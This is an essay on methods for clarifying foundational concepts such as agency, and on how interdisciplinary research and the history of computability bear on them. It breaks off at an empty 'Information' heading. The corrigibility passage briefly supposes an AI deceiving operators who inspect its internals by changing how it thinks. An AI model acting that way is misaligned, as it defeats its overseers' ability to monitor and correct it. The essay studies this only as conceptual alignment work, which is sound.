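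Benson-Tilsen's *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023) includes a fictional exchange in which one character proposes to make an AI honest, ask it what its plans would lead to, and reject the bad plans. To get honest reports, he would train a separate program to read facts from the AI's internal workings. The other character replies that this will work for facts that developers can check, such as where the cheese is in a maze, but not for ideas that are new to humans. For example, a grandmaster can't explain that she is "weakening the pawn chain" to a beginner who knows only how single pieces attack and defend, unless she teaches him the new concept.

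Benson-Tilsen thinks the separate program is a reasonable project, but that it has already dropped what made honesty attractive. An honest mind speaks from the same point of view from which it plans, so its plans can't be hidden, which a separate reader can't guarantee. Each move in the exchange is sensible, but together they have changed the subject, as Strawson feared.

Researchers who formalize a concept too early can prove theorems and feel productive while learning little about the original question. For example, a utility function that rewards a system for whatever it does is easy to reason about, but if maximizing it counts as agency, then a rock is an agent. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher trained in theoretical computer science, admits that he rushed to define goal-directedness mathematically without carefully checking whether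 the definition fitted the idea.

Shimi also warns against judging such definitions by mathematicians' standards. A definition may need to be messy to be accurate, and in his experience basic tools such as graphs and probability are usually enough. He recommends imagining that the definition has failed and looking for the reason, building several simple models that contradict one another, or staying informal for a while. Another option is to start with one practical use of the concept, though a commenter added that one is rarely enough and suggested at least three, as a navigator takes several bearings to find a position. Shimi thinks philosophers, by contrast, should build more mathematical models, because their training already makes them suspicious of formal work.

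### Revising many concepts together

Carnap replaced concepts one at a time, and Brun lists this focus on individual concepts among the method's limits. Benson-Tilsen thinks this approach fails for agency because each concept depends on others that are also faulty.

Suppose someone wants to define a "corrigible" AI, meaning one that lets people correct it. She starts from the statement that a corrigible agent doesn't optimise to deceive its operators. A good definition should make this statement true, but she can't check that without knowing what optimising is. Perhaps it means steering the world into a small set of possible states. She then has to decide what "the world" includes. If the operators can inspect the AI's internal workings, the AI could deceive them by changing how it thinks, so "the world" must include the AI's own thinking. Her attempt to define corrigibility has therefore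 led her to ask where the boundary between an agent and the world lies.

Benson-Tilsen compares this to Indra's net, an infinite net with a jewel at every knot, each reflecting all the others. He thinks people usually respond by giving up or by patching the old concepts just enough to cope with the immediate problem. With Newcomb's problem, for instance, they notice that those who take one box end up richer and that the arguments for calling them irrational are shaky, but then dismiss the case as impossible or vague. Someone who followed up on these observations might find a better theory of decisions. Defenders of taking two boxes would say they have answered the problem rather than avoided it.

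He also suspects that some improvements need several changes at once, because making only one of them leaves people worse off than before. For example, muons are particles that form high in the atmosphere and last about two microseconds on average, long enough for light to travel only about 660 metres. Yet many of them reach the ground, about 10 kilometres below. According to relativity, a muon moving at 99.9% of the speed of light ages about 22 times more slowly than a clock on the ground, so it lasts long enough to arrive. But in the muon's own frame of reference it lasts the usual two microseconds, so it can reach the ground only if the distance is shorter, about 450 metres. Someone who accepted the new concept of time but kept the old one of distance would have to conclude that the muon both does and doesn't reach the ground.

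This supports the claim that some revisions belong together, but not the claim that people must look for them together. Einstein began by asking when distant events are simultaneous, and the changes to the concepts of time and distance both followed from his answer. Benson-Tilsen says convincing examples of the problem are hard to give, partly because people find them only after long work on a particular confusion, and the examples are hard to convey to others.

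His proposed remedy is to prepare all the relevant concepts before trying to perfect any of them. He lists about a hundred, from "agency" and "goal" to "error", "boundary" and "possible". A researcher chooses one that matters to a promising idea, such as "action", and collects clear examples, clear non-examples and cases where it is unclear whether it makes sense to ask if the concept applies. She writes down the different intuitions behind the word and looks for cases that separate them. She also asks what people were trying to say when they used it, and which formal definitions capture part of it.

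Next she collects the demands on the concept. These include true statements that use it, definitions that depend on it, and places where two uses conflict. She also asks whether she could do without the concept, because the exercise otherwise favours keeping it. She stops once her notes are good enough to help somebody working on "decision", even though she doesn't yet fully understand "action".

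Benson-Tilsen gives less exact instructions for inventing new concepts. He suggests restating a thought many times with a different emphasis each time, or describing a situation at length in old terms and then trying to compress the description. For example, a chess beginner who has read a paragraph about pawns that protect other pawns may arrive at the idea of a pawn chain. If a new concept seems worthwhile, the researcher gives it a new name, rewrites the earlier examples and statements with it, and checks whether they are clearer or raise new problems. She also tries changing neighbouring concepts in pairs, and occasionally returns to the larger question to see which confusions still matter.

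Much of this advice is old. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician and philosopher Johann Heinrich Lambert recommended in 1771 that before redefining a concept, one should analyse its ambiguities, synonyms, examples, counterexamples, related concepts, purposes and history. Benson-Tilsen's main addition is the attempt to analyse a whole network of concepts this way and to keep returning to earlier results.

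A network of a hundred concepts contains 4,950 pairs, so spending an hour on each pair, at forty hours a week, would take more than two years. Benson-Tilsen expects relatively few of the connections to be essential, but researchers would first have to find out which. As a shortcut, a commenter proposed leaving words such as "probability" and "cause" to the sciences that already have good theories of them, defining agency in those terms, and testing the results in simulated worlds. This would save a lot of work, though the commenter conceded that the established theories may not be final.

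Benson-Tilsen lists several difficulties. People who generate many ideas but judge them badly will repeat the same mistakes in each one. Questioning what words mean can turn into refusing to let anyone use any word, a trap he names after Wittgenstein. There is no agreed set of basic concepts from which to define the rest. One part of a mind may make sense only in the context of the whole mind, which nobody understands yet. An agent that can change itself may also stop fitting any description of it.

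He also warns that people project their own minds onto other systems without noticing. Someone who imagines being a bat may picture a ghostly map of the cave, unaware that she is using her own sense of three-dimensional space. Similarly, someone might predict that a language model will become generally intelligent once it gets feedback from the world, because she imagines how much feedback would help her and forgets the machinery in her own head that makes it so useful.

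He describes his method as "not sophisticated or tested", and offers it as the first obvious thing to try.

### "Agent", applied to a thermostat

A small version of the exercise shows what these methods can do. For clear cases, we can take the woman deciding whether to bet on 8,051, who is an agent, and a rock, which is not. The thermostat is the unclear case. Four statements about agents seem plausible:

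- An agent can try to do something and fail.
- An agent would act differently if its actions had different effects.
- An agent's goals are its own.
- Whether something is an agent doesn't depend on who is describing it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" provides a first candidate for a definition of an agent. People take this stance when they predict what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. On this view, an agent is a system whose behaviour the stance predicts well. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes that it is at 18, and therefore turns on the heating. If somebody puts a lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat wrongly believes that the room is warm and leaves the heating off while the room gets cold. Dennett's account therefore keeps the idea that an agent can fail to get what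 it wants.

Dennett's account loses the sharp difference between the thermostat and the woman, because they differ only in how much the intentional stance helps us predict them. A simple rule about temperatures predicts the thermostat as well as the stance does. But hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, and assuming that the program wants to win works much better. The account also seems to make agency depend on the person doing the predicting. Dennett replied that the patterns in behaviour are real even if nobody notices them.

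The second candidate, proposed by Kenton and colleagues, turns the statement about different effects into a definition. It excludes the ordinary thermostat, which keeps switching on a heater that now cools the room. But suppose a thermostat that can learn measures 18 degrees, switches on the altered heater and then measures 17. It then leaves the heater off when the room is cold and uses it when the room is too hot. This thermostat counts as an agent without its designers, because it changes its policy when its actions have different effects.

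A Breaker could offer a newly hatched sea turtle as a counterexample. Hatchlings crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. Near a lit road, they may crawl inland and keep going. In reaching the sea, the turtle is like the ordinary thermostat, and evolution is like the thermostat's designers. Yet most people would still say that the turtle is trying to get somewhere. The definition is exact and separates the two thermostats well, but it matches the ordinary notion less closely than it first appears to.

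The third candidate, from Abel and colleagues, is to ask only whether a system is an agent relative to an observer's frame. In one frame the system is the thermostat, and in another it includes the designers, so the two verdicts no longer conflict. This gives up the statement that agency doesn't depend on who is describing it. Physicists gave up something similar when they stopped asking whether a passenger on a train is really moving and asked what she is moving relative to. But they also have rules for converting speeds from one frame to another. If the passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30, she is moving at 31 relative to the ground. Researchers would need comparable rules for agency to make its frames as useful.

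None of the three explains what makes a goal a system's own. This matters because changing "agent" alone creates a new problem. If we accept that the ordinary thermostat is not an agent, we can't also say that the one next to the lamp failed to keep the room warm and that only agents can fail, though we want to say both. The obvious repair is to say that a non-agent can fail at a job somebody else assigned it, but only an agent can fail at its own aim. But then we need to know what makes an aim one's own, which raises the questions of what the self is and where its boundary lies. Questions do seem to spread as Benson-Tilsen described, and here they lead back to the dispute between Barandiaran and colleagues, who think an organism draws its own boundary, and Abel and colleagues, who think an observer does.

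The exercise still produces useful terms. We could say that the ordinary thermostat "regulates" the temperature and that the learning one also "adapts". Both terms are fairly exact, and researchers who disagree about agency could agree on how to apply them. Someone who knows that a device regulates but doesn't adapt can predict that it will fail when somebody alters the heater. If she still wonders whether it is really an agent, Yudkowsky would suspect that only her central unit is unsettled. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that she has left out the difference between a goal set by somebody else and one that arises from the system's own need to survive. We can't tell from the new terms which of them is right.

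### Whether the methods beat unguided thinking

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people achieve more with these methods than they would have without them. The evidence for explication is mostly a list of successes. Like Project Hindsight and TRACES, it leaves out the failures. Some of the successes also happened without the written method, such as Linnaeus's classification of whales as mammals in 1758, almost two centuries before Carnap published his criteria. Brun thinks that explications are everywhere in science and philosophy, often under other names. If so, replacing concepts is plainly useful, but it is unclear whether people do it better when they follow explicit rules.

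The evidence for the other methods is mostly testimony. Demski says that seeing the Builder and Breaker roles written down clarified some things for him, and Shimi's warnings come from his own mistakes. Yudkowsky estimates that at least 20% of a skilled reasoner's practical effectiveness comes from not stopping too early, but he presents this as an impression, not a measurement. Philosophers still disagree about most of their big questions more than 250 years after Lambert gave his advice, though probably few of them have followed it as a procedure.

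A modest experiment could test whether Benson-Tilsen's questions help. Researchers could give the puzzle about 8 plus infinity to students who have never studied infinite collections, and give half of them the questions as well. If 10% of the students found the pairing test without the questions and 20% found it with them, the study would need about 200 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Examiners could grade the answers because Cantor found a good one, but a similar experiment on agency would have no known good answer to grade against.

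## How participation by many disciplines affects conceptual work

Carnap, Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen describe methods that one person can follow alone, but people from several disciplines can also pursue a foundational question together. In multidisciplinary work, they study the same subject side by side, each using their own field's concepts and methods, while in interdisciplinary work they merge these. Biologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists already work on agency, so it matters whether involving several disciplines makes a better concept easier to find or just adds to the confusion.

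### What outsiders bring

Outsiders sometimes bring mathematics that a field lacks. Biologists used to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death by saying that restraint is good for the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith, a former aircraft engineer, and George Price, who had trained as a chemist, tried game theory instead, which mathematicians and economists had developed to study human choices. In a simple version of their argument, animals compete for food worth 4 units, and a serious injury costs 10. "Hawks" fight until one of them is injured, while "doves" run away from hawks and split the food with other doves. If 40% of the animals are hawks, a hawk gains on average

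0.4 × (4 − 10)/2 + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2

and a dove gains 0.6 × 4/2 = 1.2 as well. Doves do better if there are more hawks than this, and hawks do better if there are fewer, so the mixture is stable even though no animal acts for the good of the species. Maynard Smith and Price also changed the concept they borrowed. In game theory a strategy had been a plan that somebody chooses, and they used the word for behaviour that an animal inherits.

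People from another field also know different examples. A programmer who assumes that an agent has one body might learn from a marine biologist about the Portuguese man-of-war. It looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of many small animals, some of which catch prey while others digest it. She would then have to decide whether it is one agent or many, a question that never came up with her usual examples.

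People from outside a field may notice assumptions that its members no longer state. An economist usually starts with people's preferences and works out what they will choose, whereas a developmental psychologist studies how children come to have preferences. The economist's approach works well for explaining prices, but someone who knew no other approach might never ask what makes a goal a system's own, because all her models take goals as given.

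### What the mixture costs

When economists discuss the "principal–agent problem", they use "agent" to mean somebody who acts for somebody else, such as a manager who runs a company for its shareholders. A biologist who calls a bacterium an agent means nearly the opposite, that it acts on its own behalf. Research on how beliefs spread through groups has a similar difficulty with "polarization". The philosopher Zollman (2025) points out in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that the word refers to a large cluster of different concepts.

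People may also borrow a concept without the conditions that made it useful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, warned other fields about this in 1956.

It is also hard for anyone to know what work exists in a mixed field, let alone judge all of it. In one simple model of opinion, each person repeatedly replaces her view with an average of her neighbours' views. Zollman notes that researchers have invented this model several times. The best-known inventors are a social psychologist in 1956, a statistician in 1974, and a philosopher and a mathematician in 1981. Errors can also escape notice because it is hard for one reviewer to judge every part of a paper. If a paper uses a theorem to support advice about hiring, one reviewer may check the economics and trust the mathematics, while the other checks the mathematics and trusts the economics.

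### Cooperating without shared meanings

People can sometimes work together without agreeing on what their words mean. Traders who speak different languages often develop a simplified one that covers only what they need for trade. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison argued that scientists do something similar in settings he called "trading zones".

One of his examples is the laboratory in Massachusetts where physicists and engineers developed radar during the Second World War. Radar sets carried microwaves through hollow metal pipes, and the engineers needed to know how much of a signal got past a bend or a junction. The physicist Julian Schwinger could calculate this from the equations for electromagnetic fields, but the full solution was of little use to circuit designers. So the physicists described each junction as a small circuit of familiar parts that gave the same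 output for the same input. Engineers could use this description without knowing field theory, and the two groups never had to agree about what a field is.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described a different arrangement in 1989. In the early twentieth century, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell built up a museum of vertebrates at Berkeley with help from trappers and amateur naturalists. A trapper might see a dead badger as something to sell, while an amateur might see it as a piece of a disappearing California. Grinnell wanted evidence for his ideas about how environments shape evolution, so he asked collectors to record where and when they caught each animal and what the habitat was like. Everyone could then use the same labelled specimens for their own purposes. Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects".

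Both arrangements let people cooperate while a conceptual question stays open. This suits someone building radar better than someone who wants to know what a field is. The thermostat that learns could serve as a boundary object for agency. A biologist and a programmer could both experiment on it and exchange results about when it "adapts". Because they could do this without agreeing whether it is an agent, they would have little reason to settle that question.

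Trading can still change people's concepts in the long run. Schwinger later said that his radar work taught him to separate the parts of a theory that an experiment can probe from those it can't. He used this lesson in his theory of electrons and light, for which he shared a Nobel Prize.

### Varied groups and the best individuals

Computer simulations can show more exactly when variety might help. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page represented a problem as a loop of points with random heights, where a higher point is a better answer. In one version, the loop has 2,000 points with heights from 1 to 100, and a problem solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

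Suppose the solver (4, 12, 5) starts at point 112, which has a height of 80. It checks the point 4 steps ahead, which has a height of only 62, so it stays where it is. It then checks the point 12 steps ahead, which has a height of 91, and moves there, to point 124. None of its steps leads higher from there, so it stops, and the next member of the group, (7, 2, 9), takes over. Its step of 7 leads to point 131, which has a height of 94, and there it gets stuck. On the first solver's next turn, its step of 4 leads to point 135, which has a height of 98. On its own, the first solver would have stopped at 124, and the second might never have left 112. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls such gains superadditive because the tools achieve more together than separately.

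In a simulation, Hong and Page found that a group of randomly chosen solvers usually did better than a group of the individually best ones. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, using groups of nine on 1,000 landscapes. The random groups reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the groups of best solvers, and scored higher on 97.6% of the landscapes.

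A group of the best solvers does worse than a random group because its members are too alike. On one landscape, all nine of the best solvers used steps of 4 and 12, and they had only five different step lengths among them. The chance that nine random solvers all lack a particular step length is about (9/12)⁹, or 7.5%, so a random group has about eleven of the twelve on average. The random group stops only when none of its step lengths leads higher.

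Hong and Page also offered a theorem, and Page later wrote that it was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". Ten years after the original paper, *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, gave a counterexample. Hong and Page had assumed that at every point except the highest, at least one solver would move, and took this to mean that somebody could always improve the answer. But suppose that points *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have heights of 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver moves from *b* to *c*, another moves from *c* to *b*, and a third moves only from *a* to *d*. A group that starts at *b* can go back and forth between *b* and *c* forever without getting higher.

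Forbidding ties in height repairs the theorem, but Thompson considered the repaired version trivial. Suppose there are six kinds of solver, and someone rolls a die fifty times to choose a group. The group will include all six kinds more than 99.9% of the time, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the highest point. Now suppose someone rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the best fifty solvers. These will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver, a group that a company choosing among real applicants couldn't hire. By assumption, the best solver sometimes fails, and fifty copies of it do no better than one. The varied group therefore wins because it contains the best solver and all the others.

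Thompson also objected to the word "diversity". Hong and Page had measured diversity by counting the positions in which two lists of steps differ, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are as diverse as possible even though they contain the same steps. Thompson argued that one could just as well call the measure "hostility" and conclude that companies should hire people who dislike one another. Groups she built to have the highest possible diversity score did worse than typical random groups, and she concluded that randomness had helped, rather than diversity.

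Grim and colleagues responded by measuring variety differently, as the number of step lengths a group covers. Groups they chose to cover as many step lengths as possible did significantly better than random ones, so this kind of variety did help. A mathematician's counterexamples had shown that a concept in social science was vague, and others then replaced it with a more exact one that worked better, which is an example of what Carnap called explication.

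The paper's wider reception shows how shallow borrowing between disciplines can be. Grim and colleagues report that one author cited its "theorems" to argue that doctors should move away from evidence-based medicine towards a plurality of approaches. The paper's model, a loop of random numbers, does not support that conclusion.

The best solvers in the original model were also not really experts, because the heights were random and doing well on one landscape gave a solver no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore made the landscapes smoother by assigning random heights only to some points and drawing straight lines between them. Solvers that did well on one smooth landscape then tended to do well on others. For example, a step of 1 is good for climbing any slope, and a step of 12 is good for crossing valleys. Once the random heights were more than about four points apart on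 average, groups of the best solvers scored slightly higher than random groups. At an average spacing of six, they scored 0.760 on a scale up to 1, against 0.756 for random groups. But random groups could again score higher if solvers had more step lengths to choose from. At a spacing of eight, this happened when steps could be as long as 24.

Other critics draw stronger conclusions. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to make what it considers a fairer comparison and derives the opposite, that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. Experience with real groups is mixed too. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that individual ability tends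 to matter more than diversity on difficult technical or mathematical problems.

Like Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle, the model assumes that everyone can recognise an improvement, but people often can't do this with definitions of agency. A biologist might revise a definition to include bacteria, and an engineer might change it back because she can no longer use it to identify which programs plan ahead. They would be like the two solvers that move between *b* and *c*, each convinced that it had made progress. Variety should help more with parts of the question where people can recognise a better answer, such as how to estimate in five seconds the chance that 8,051 is prime.

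### When researchers should share less

Bringing people together may also make them agree too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers who have a familiar treatment and a new one that might be better or worse. Researcher A puts the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, B at 0.49, C at 0.51 and D at 0.66. Each tests whichever treatment she thinks is better, so only C and D try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D each get a slightly discouraging result that has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

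Each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D's odds begin at 0.66/0.34 ≈ 1.94. If she hears about both results, they become

1.94 × (2/3)² ≈ 0.86

which is a probability of about 0.46. The others fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again, and they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so this would happen about one time in six.

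If D had known only about her own result, her odds would have been about 1.29, a probability of 0.56, and she would have kept testing. If the researchers sit in a ring and each hears only from the two beside her, the new treatment survives when C and D sit opposite each other. Sharing less therefore improves the researchers' chances, but in two of the three possible seating arrangements C and D sit side by side and the treatment is still abandoned.

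Zollman simulated larger groups of researchers who start with random beliefs and test treatments repeatedly. In 10,000 runs of each arrangement, groups in a ring reached the right answer more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but took longer. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the chance of success was about 97% in a ring and 89% with full sharing.

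These figures depend on how hard the problem is. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Among 1,000 patients, the better treatment cures one more person on average, while chance typically changes the number by about sixteen. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the success rate, the number of patients and the number of researchers. They found that sharing less helped only when the treatments were very similar, there were few researchers, and each collected little data at a time, and that otherwise it slowed everyone down.

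Something like Zollman's story may have happened in medicine. In 1954 a gastroenterologist looked for bacteria in stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients and found none, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that bacteria cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman (2009) uses the case to argue that a community benefits from temporary, but not permanent, differences of opinion.

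Experiments on people have given mixed results. Zollman cites several in which volunteers in a network searched for good solutions, and limiting what they could see sometimes improved the group's performance. But in 2012, when Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of sixteen search a map for hidden oil, the better-connected groups did better, although theorists had expected poorly connected groups to have the advantage on that kind of problem.

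Judgements about definitions might be unreliable enough for Zollman's worry to apply. A counterexample can at first seem fatal to a definition that needs only a small repair, as Thompson's first counterexample did. If everyone working on a definition of agency heard such an objection at once and gave up, nobody would look for the repair. This is a reason to let some groups develop their own definitions for a time. But Zollman's model also assumes that continued testing tends to reveal the truth, and a group working alone on a confused concept may only become more attached to it.

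*Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) distinguishes what people know from how well they solve problems. In the paper's simulations, mixing people of different abilities worked best. But over the long run, it was better to keep people with similar knowledge near one another, because this preserved the differences between groups. If real disciplines work the same way, a centre for research on agency might do better to have biologists and computer scientists work in separate groups that meet regularly than to merge them into a single department.

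### What millions of papers show

Studies of published research avoid the artificial assumptions of these models, but have to measure ideas indirectly. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined the references of 17.9 million papers. They measured how unusual each pair of cited journals was by comparing how often papers cited both with how often this would happen by chance. About 9% of the papers that mostly cited familiar pairs but also included some very unusual ones were among the most-cited 5%. The figure was between 5% and 6% for papers with only one of these features, and about 2% for papers with neither. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual pairs to familiar ones.

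Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, used tens of millions of papers and patents to model which keywords and which cited journals would appear together. They counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. Surprising work was more likely to be in the top 10% by citations. It came more from people in one field who published solutions for readers in a distant field than from mixed teams or researchers with mixed backgrounds. On this evidence, inviting visitors from other fields might work as well for research on agency as assembling a permanent team from every discipline.

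Interdisciplinary work does not always involve unusual combinations. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of cognitive science, which has combined psychology with linguistics and computer science since the 1970s, so a new paper that combines them may contain nothing novel. Findings on the impact of interdisciplinary work are mixed. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* finds that work combining distant fields has more impact, but cites an earlier study in which Dutch physics programmes that published more outside physics had less impact than those at the core of the field.

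The size of the team may matter too. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how far each had displaced earlier work. If *a* later papers cite a paper but none of its references, *b* cite both, and *c* cite only its references, its disruption score is

(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*)

For example, if *a* is 30, *b* is 10 and *c* is 60, the score is 0.2. As teams grew from one person to fifty, papers fell by 70 percentile points on this measure, patents by 30 and software by 50. Most of the effect appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so differences in who joins larger teams weren't the main cause.

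But the score also depends on how many references authors include. Suppose later authors write longer reference lists, and 10 of the 30 who cited only the new paper now also cite an older one. Then *a* and *b* are both 20, and the score falls to 0, although nobody's ideas have changed. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued in 2024 that longer reference lists distort the measure in this way. In their analysis, disruption fell only slightly as teams grew, and began to rise at about eight authors.

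All these studies leave out projects that nobody funded. In 2016, Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to a major Australian research programme over five years, funded or not. They scored each proposal by how far apart its fields were on a tree of disciplines. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded, in every year and regardless of the main field, the number of collaborators and the university. The study doesn't show whether the panels were biased or the proposals were weaker.

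If the panels were biased against proposals that combine fields, this could also explain some of the success of published work that combines them. Suppose reviewers receive 100 single-field proposals and 100 combined ones, and ten of each are outstanding. They fund 40 single-field proposals and only 20 combined ones, including all the outstanding ones. Then a quarter of the funded single-field projects will be outstanding, compared with half of the combined ones, even though the two sets of proposals were equally good.

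### Citations and clear concepts

Citations can show that people in other fields have noticed a piece of work, and roughly when and where its ideas spread. They are less informative about its quality. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* uses expected citations to predict which research ideas will have impact, but acknowledges that citations vary between fields, depend on social dynamics and don't fully capture originality.

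Citation counts are a poor guide to whether a concept has become clearer. Hong and Page's paper attracted wide attention across many disciplines, even though its theorem lacked a condition and its measure of diversity didn't track what made groups succeed. A citation count would include people who misused the result as well as those who corrected it. A very successful concept may also stop attracting citations. For example, hardly anyone who compares infinite collections by pairing their members still cites Cantor.

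A more direct test would be to give a definition of agency to biologists, economists and programmers, and ask them separately to apply it to twenty systems that its authors had never discussed. If they agreed more often than people given only the word "agent", the definition would have made the concept more exact. They might still agree on a useless concept, so researchers would also need to check whether it helped predict something, such as which of the twenty systems would stop working if their surroundings changed.

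## Computation, information, energy and the gene

In the 1930s, several logicians, working largely apart, defined what it means to calculate something by rote. Their definitions looked very different but turned out to agree on every case. This is probably the clearest example of people answering a foundational question. Different kinds of people clarified the concepts of information, energy and the gene, often without trying to.

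### Computation

Mathematicians used rote methods for centuries without needing to define exactly what a rote method was. A pupil doing long multiplication follows a finite list of exact instructions, needs only pencil and paper, uses no ingenuity and finishes after finitely many steps. Logicians call such a method "effective". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), David Hilbert was largely responsible for first drawing attention to the need to analyse the idea precisely. In 1917 he told the Swiss Mathematical Society that the study of what people can decide in a finite number of operations would be an important new field.

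Hilbert also posed a definite problem, which was to find a rote test for whether a formula is provable in a logic that includes words such as "all" and "some". The simplest part of logic, which lacks these words, already had such a test. For example, "A implies A" passes because it is true whether A is true or false. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called finding a test for the richer logic the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected somebody to find one.

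The concept of an effective method might have stayed vague if someone had found a rote test for whether any given mathematical statement can be proved. A person who claims to have such a test can write it down for others to try. But proving that no such test exists means ruling out methods that nobody has thought of yet, which requires an exact account of what a method is. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy said in 1929 that such a test was not to be expected, but he had no way of proving it.

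An early attempt to define rote calculation failed. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the functions now known as primitive recursive, which are built from simple operations, such as adding 1, by repeating steps a number of times known in advance. Addition repeats adding 1, and multiplication repeats addition. These functions cover nearly all of ordinary arithmetic, but in 1928 Ackermann described a function that isn't among them, even though anyone could calculate it by rote.

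There is a general way to find such exceptions. Suppose we list the definitions of all the primitive recursive functions of one number, call the functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define a new function:

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

To find g(7), we look up the seventh definition, apply it to 7 and add 1. This takes no ingenuity. But g differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list.

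Better definitions followed within a few years. In 1934 Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defined a wider class of "recursive" functions. Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene worked on "lambda-definable" functions, which a person can compute by repeated substitution. In 1936 Emil Post described a worker who moves along a row of boxes, following fixed directions to mark them or erase the marks. That year Alan Turing also described an imaginary machine that reads a paper tape one square at a time and follows a finite table of rules.

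A Turing machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs only two rules. It starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), it changes the tape to 1010, then 1000, then 1100 (twelve).

Church and Kleene proved that the recursive functions and the lambda-definable functions are the same. Turing learned of Church's work while preparing his own paper and quickly proved that his machines compute exactly these functions. Later attempts to define rote calculation have all arrived at the same class. This agreement is impressive evidence that the class is the right one, but the logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, since definitions that agree could all be wrong in the same way.

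Kleene first tried to refute Church's proposal with the trick that shows the primitive recursive functions don't include every computable function, but he changed his mind when he saw why it fails here. Some Turing machines never stop. If the seventh machine runs forever when it starts with 7, a person working out g(7) never gets an output to add 1 to.

She could avoid this if a rote method told her in advance which machines stop. She could then set g(n) to 0 whenever the nth machine never stops on n, and calculate g for every number. If machines can do every rote calculation, some machine, say the kth, must calculate g. But g(k) is defined as one more than the kth machine's answer for k, which is a contradiction. So no rote method can tell which machines stop.

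Turing used a similar argument to answer Hilbert. He showed how to write a claim about what a machine will do as a formula of logic, so a test for whether a formula is provable would also predict what machines do. Since no method can do that for every machine, Hilbert's test cannot exist. Church had published the same conclusion a few months earlier.

The first definitions of computability did not persuade Gödel. According to a 1935 letter by Church, Gödel considered Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and he also doubted that his own definition covered every case. Turing's paper changed his mind because it began with the "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations for a living. Turing argued that such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can look at only a limited number of squares of paper at once, changes one symbol at a time, and has only finitely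 many states of mind that matter to the calculation.

A machine can imitate any person with the limits Turing described. If the person can take in five digits at a glance, for example, the machine can read them one at a time and keep track of them in its internal state. Anyone who accepts Turing's description of the person must therefore accept that a machine can do whatever that person can do by rote. The other definitions of computability had picked out the right functions, but Turing also gave a reason to think that no function a person can compute by rote was missing.

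Some doubts remain, but they raise much narrower questions than "what is a method?". Gödel later objected that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit. Turing's student Robin Gandy thought Turing had moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape. Other logicians have tried to prove Turing's claim from axioms, but people must then judge whether the axioms describe rote calculation correctly.

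Nearly everyone involved was a logician or a mathematician, so this case is weak evidence that foundational questions need many disciplines. Turing did borrow from outside logic when he analysed how human computers worked and took the idea of a machine seriously. He seems to have started on the problem after a lecture in which the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman described such processes as purely mechanical.

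Hilbert's decision problem is better evidence that choosing a goal can help. It attracted very able people, and it was definite enough that proving a negative answer required a clearer concept of computation. The problem was useful even though Hilbert expected a positive answer. But the concept might have emerged without him, since Gödel also needed it to state his theorems about the limits of formal systems in full generality. Post had reached many of the main ideas in the early 1920s but didn't publish them at the time.

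### Information

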